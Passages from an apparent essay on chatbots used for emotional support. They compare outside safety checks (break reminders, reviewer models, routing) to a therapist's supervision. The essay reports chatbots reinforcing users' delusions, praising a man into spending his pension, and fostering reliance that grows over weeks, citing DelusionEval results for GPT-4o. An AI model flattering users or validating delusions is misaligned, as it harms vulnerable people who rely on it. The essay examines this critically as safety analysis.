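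Break reminders don't depend on detecting a crisis. A reminder might get Tom to go to bed, which could do him more good than another message about the café. But if he returns to the same chat in the morning, all the previous day's praise is still in the context.

Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *Engagement-Optimized Care* that safeguards built around crises and single replies largely miss reliance that grows over weeks. They studied 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, following some of them for months. Most had started with practical tasks and gradually moved to personal ones. One noticed this shift only after wondering why a conversation had been so upsetting. The participants valued the support, and many kept using chatbots despite knowing the risks, often because therapy was too expensive or unavailable.

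Other parts of a product may make a model's behaviour worse. Most of the conversations in DelusionEval were originally with GPT-4o. When Moore and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same histories again, it showed delusion-related behaviour in 50.3 per cent of its new replies, far less often than the original chatbots had. How they selected the conversations probably explains part of the gap, but they also suggest that the original product may have supplied extra instructions or memories from other chats, which their test left out. Memory could help a chatbot detect that Katz's client keeps asking the same question, but it could also carry a delusion into every new conversation.

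### Whether an outside check answers the therapist claim

Someone who accepts the therapist argument could take all these checks as evidence that models cannot monitor their own influence, because a model that could would not need them. Riva and colleagues similarly say that filters and human overseers must act like a therapist for the model.

By that standard, human therapists would fail too, since they use supervisors and client questionnaires to catch what they miss. An outside check that reliably protected users would answer the practical claim that chatbots are unsafe because they can't detect the harm they do, but it wouldn't show whether the model could have detected that harm alone. A model trained to question a delusion without outside prompting, however, is doing some of the monitoring itself.

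If the software responds to a problem by adding a warning to the chatbot's context, the chatbot could be in much the same position as a therapist who receives a warning and has to go back to the client and act on it. Gemini's accurate review of Lee's conversation suggests that some models would understand the warning. Routing the conversation to another model is more like referring the client to someone else. The user may get better help, but the first model will make the same mistake with the next person unless its developers retrain it.

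The existing checks also mainly detect emergencies. OpenAI's categories cover psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance, and Tom may show none of these while a chatbot encourages him to spend his pension. An outside reviewer built from the same model might approve of this encouragement for the same reasons that the chatbot offered it. A different model or a person would be more likely to raise the question of what he would live on.

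A chatbot's reviewer can read the whole conversation, if the user's privacy settings and the law allow it, whereas a therapist's supervisor often has to rely on the therapist's account of a session. But even a complete transcript leaves out much of a person's life. Before her second admission, Ms. A had changed her medication and lost sleep while travelling, and a reviewer would have known about either only if she had told ChatGPT.
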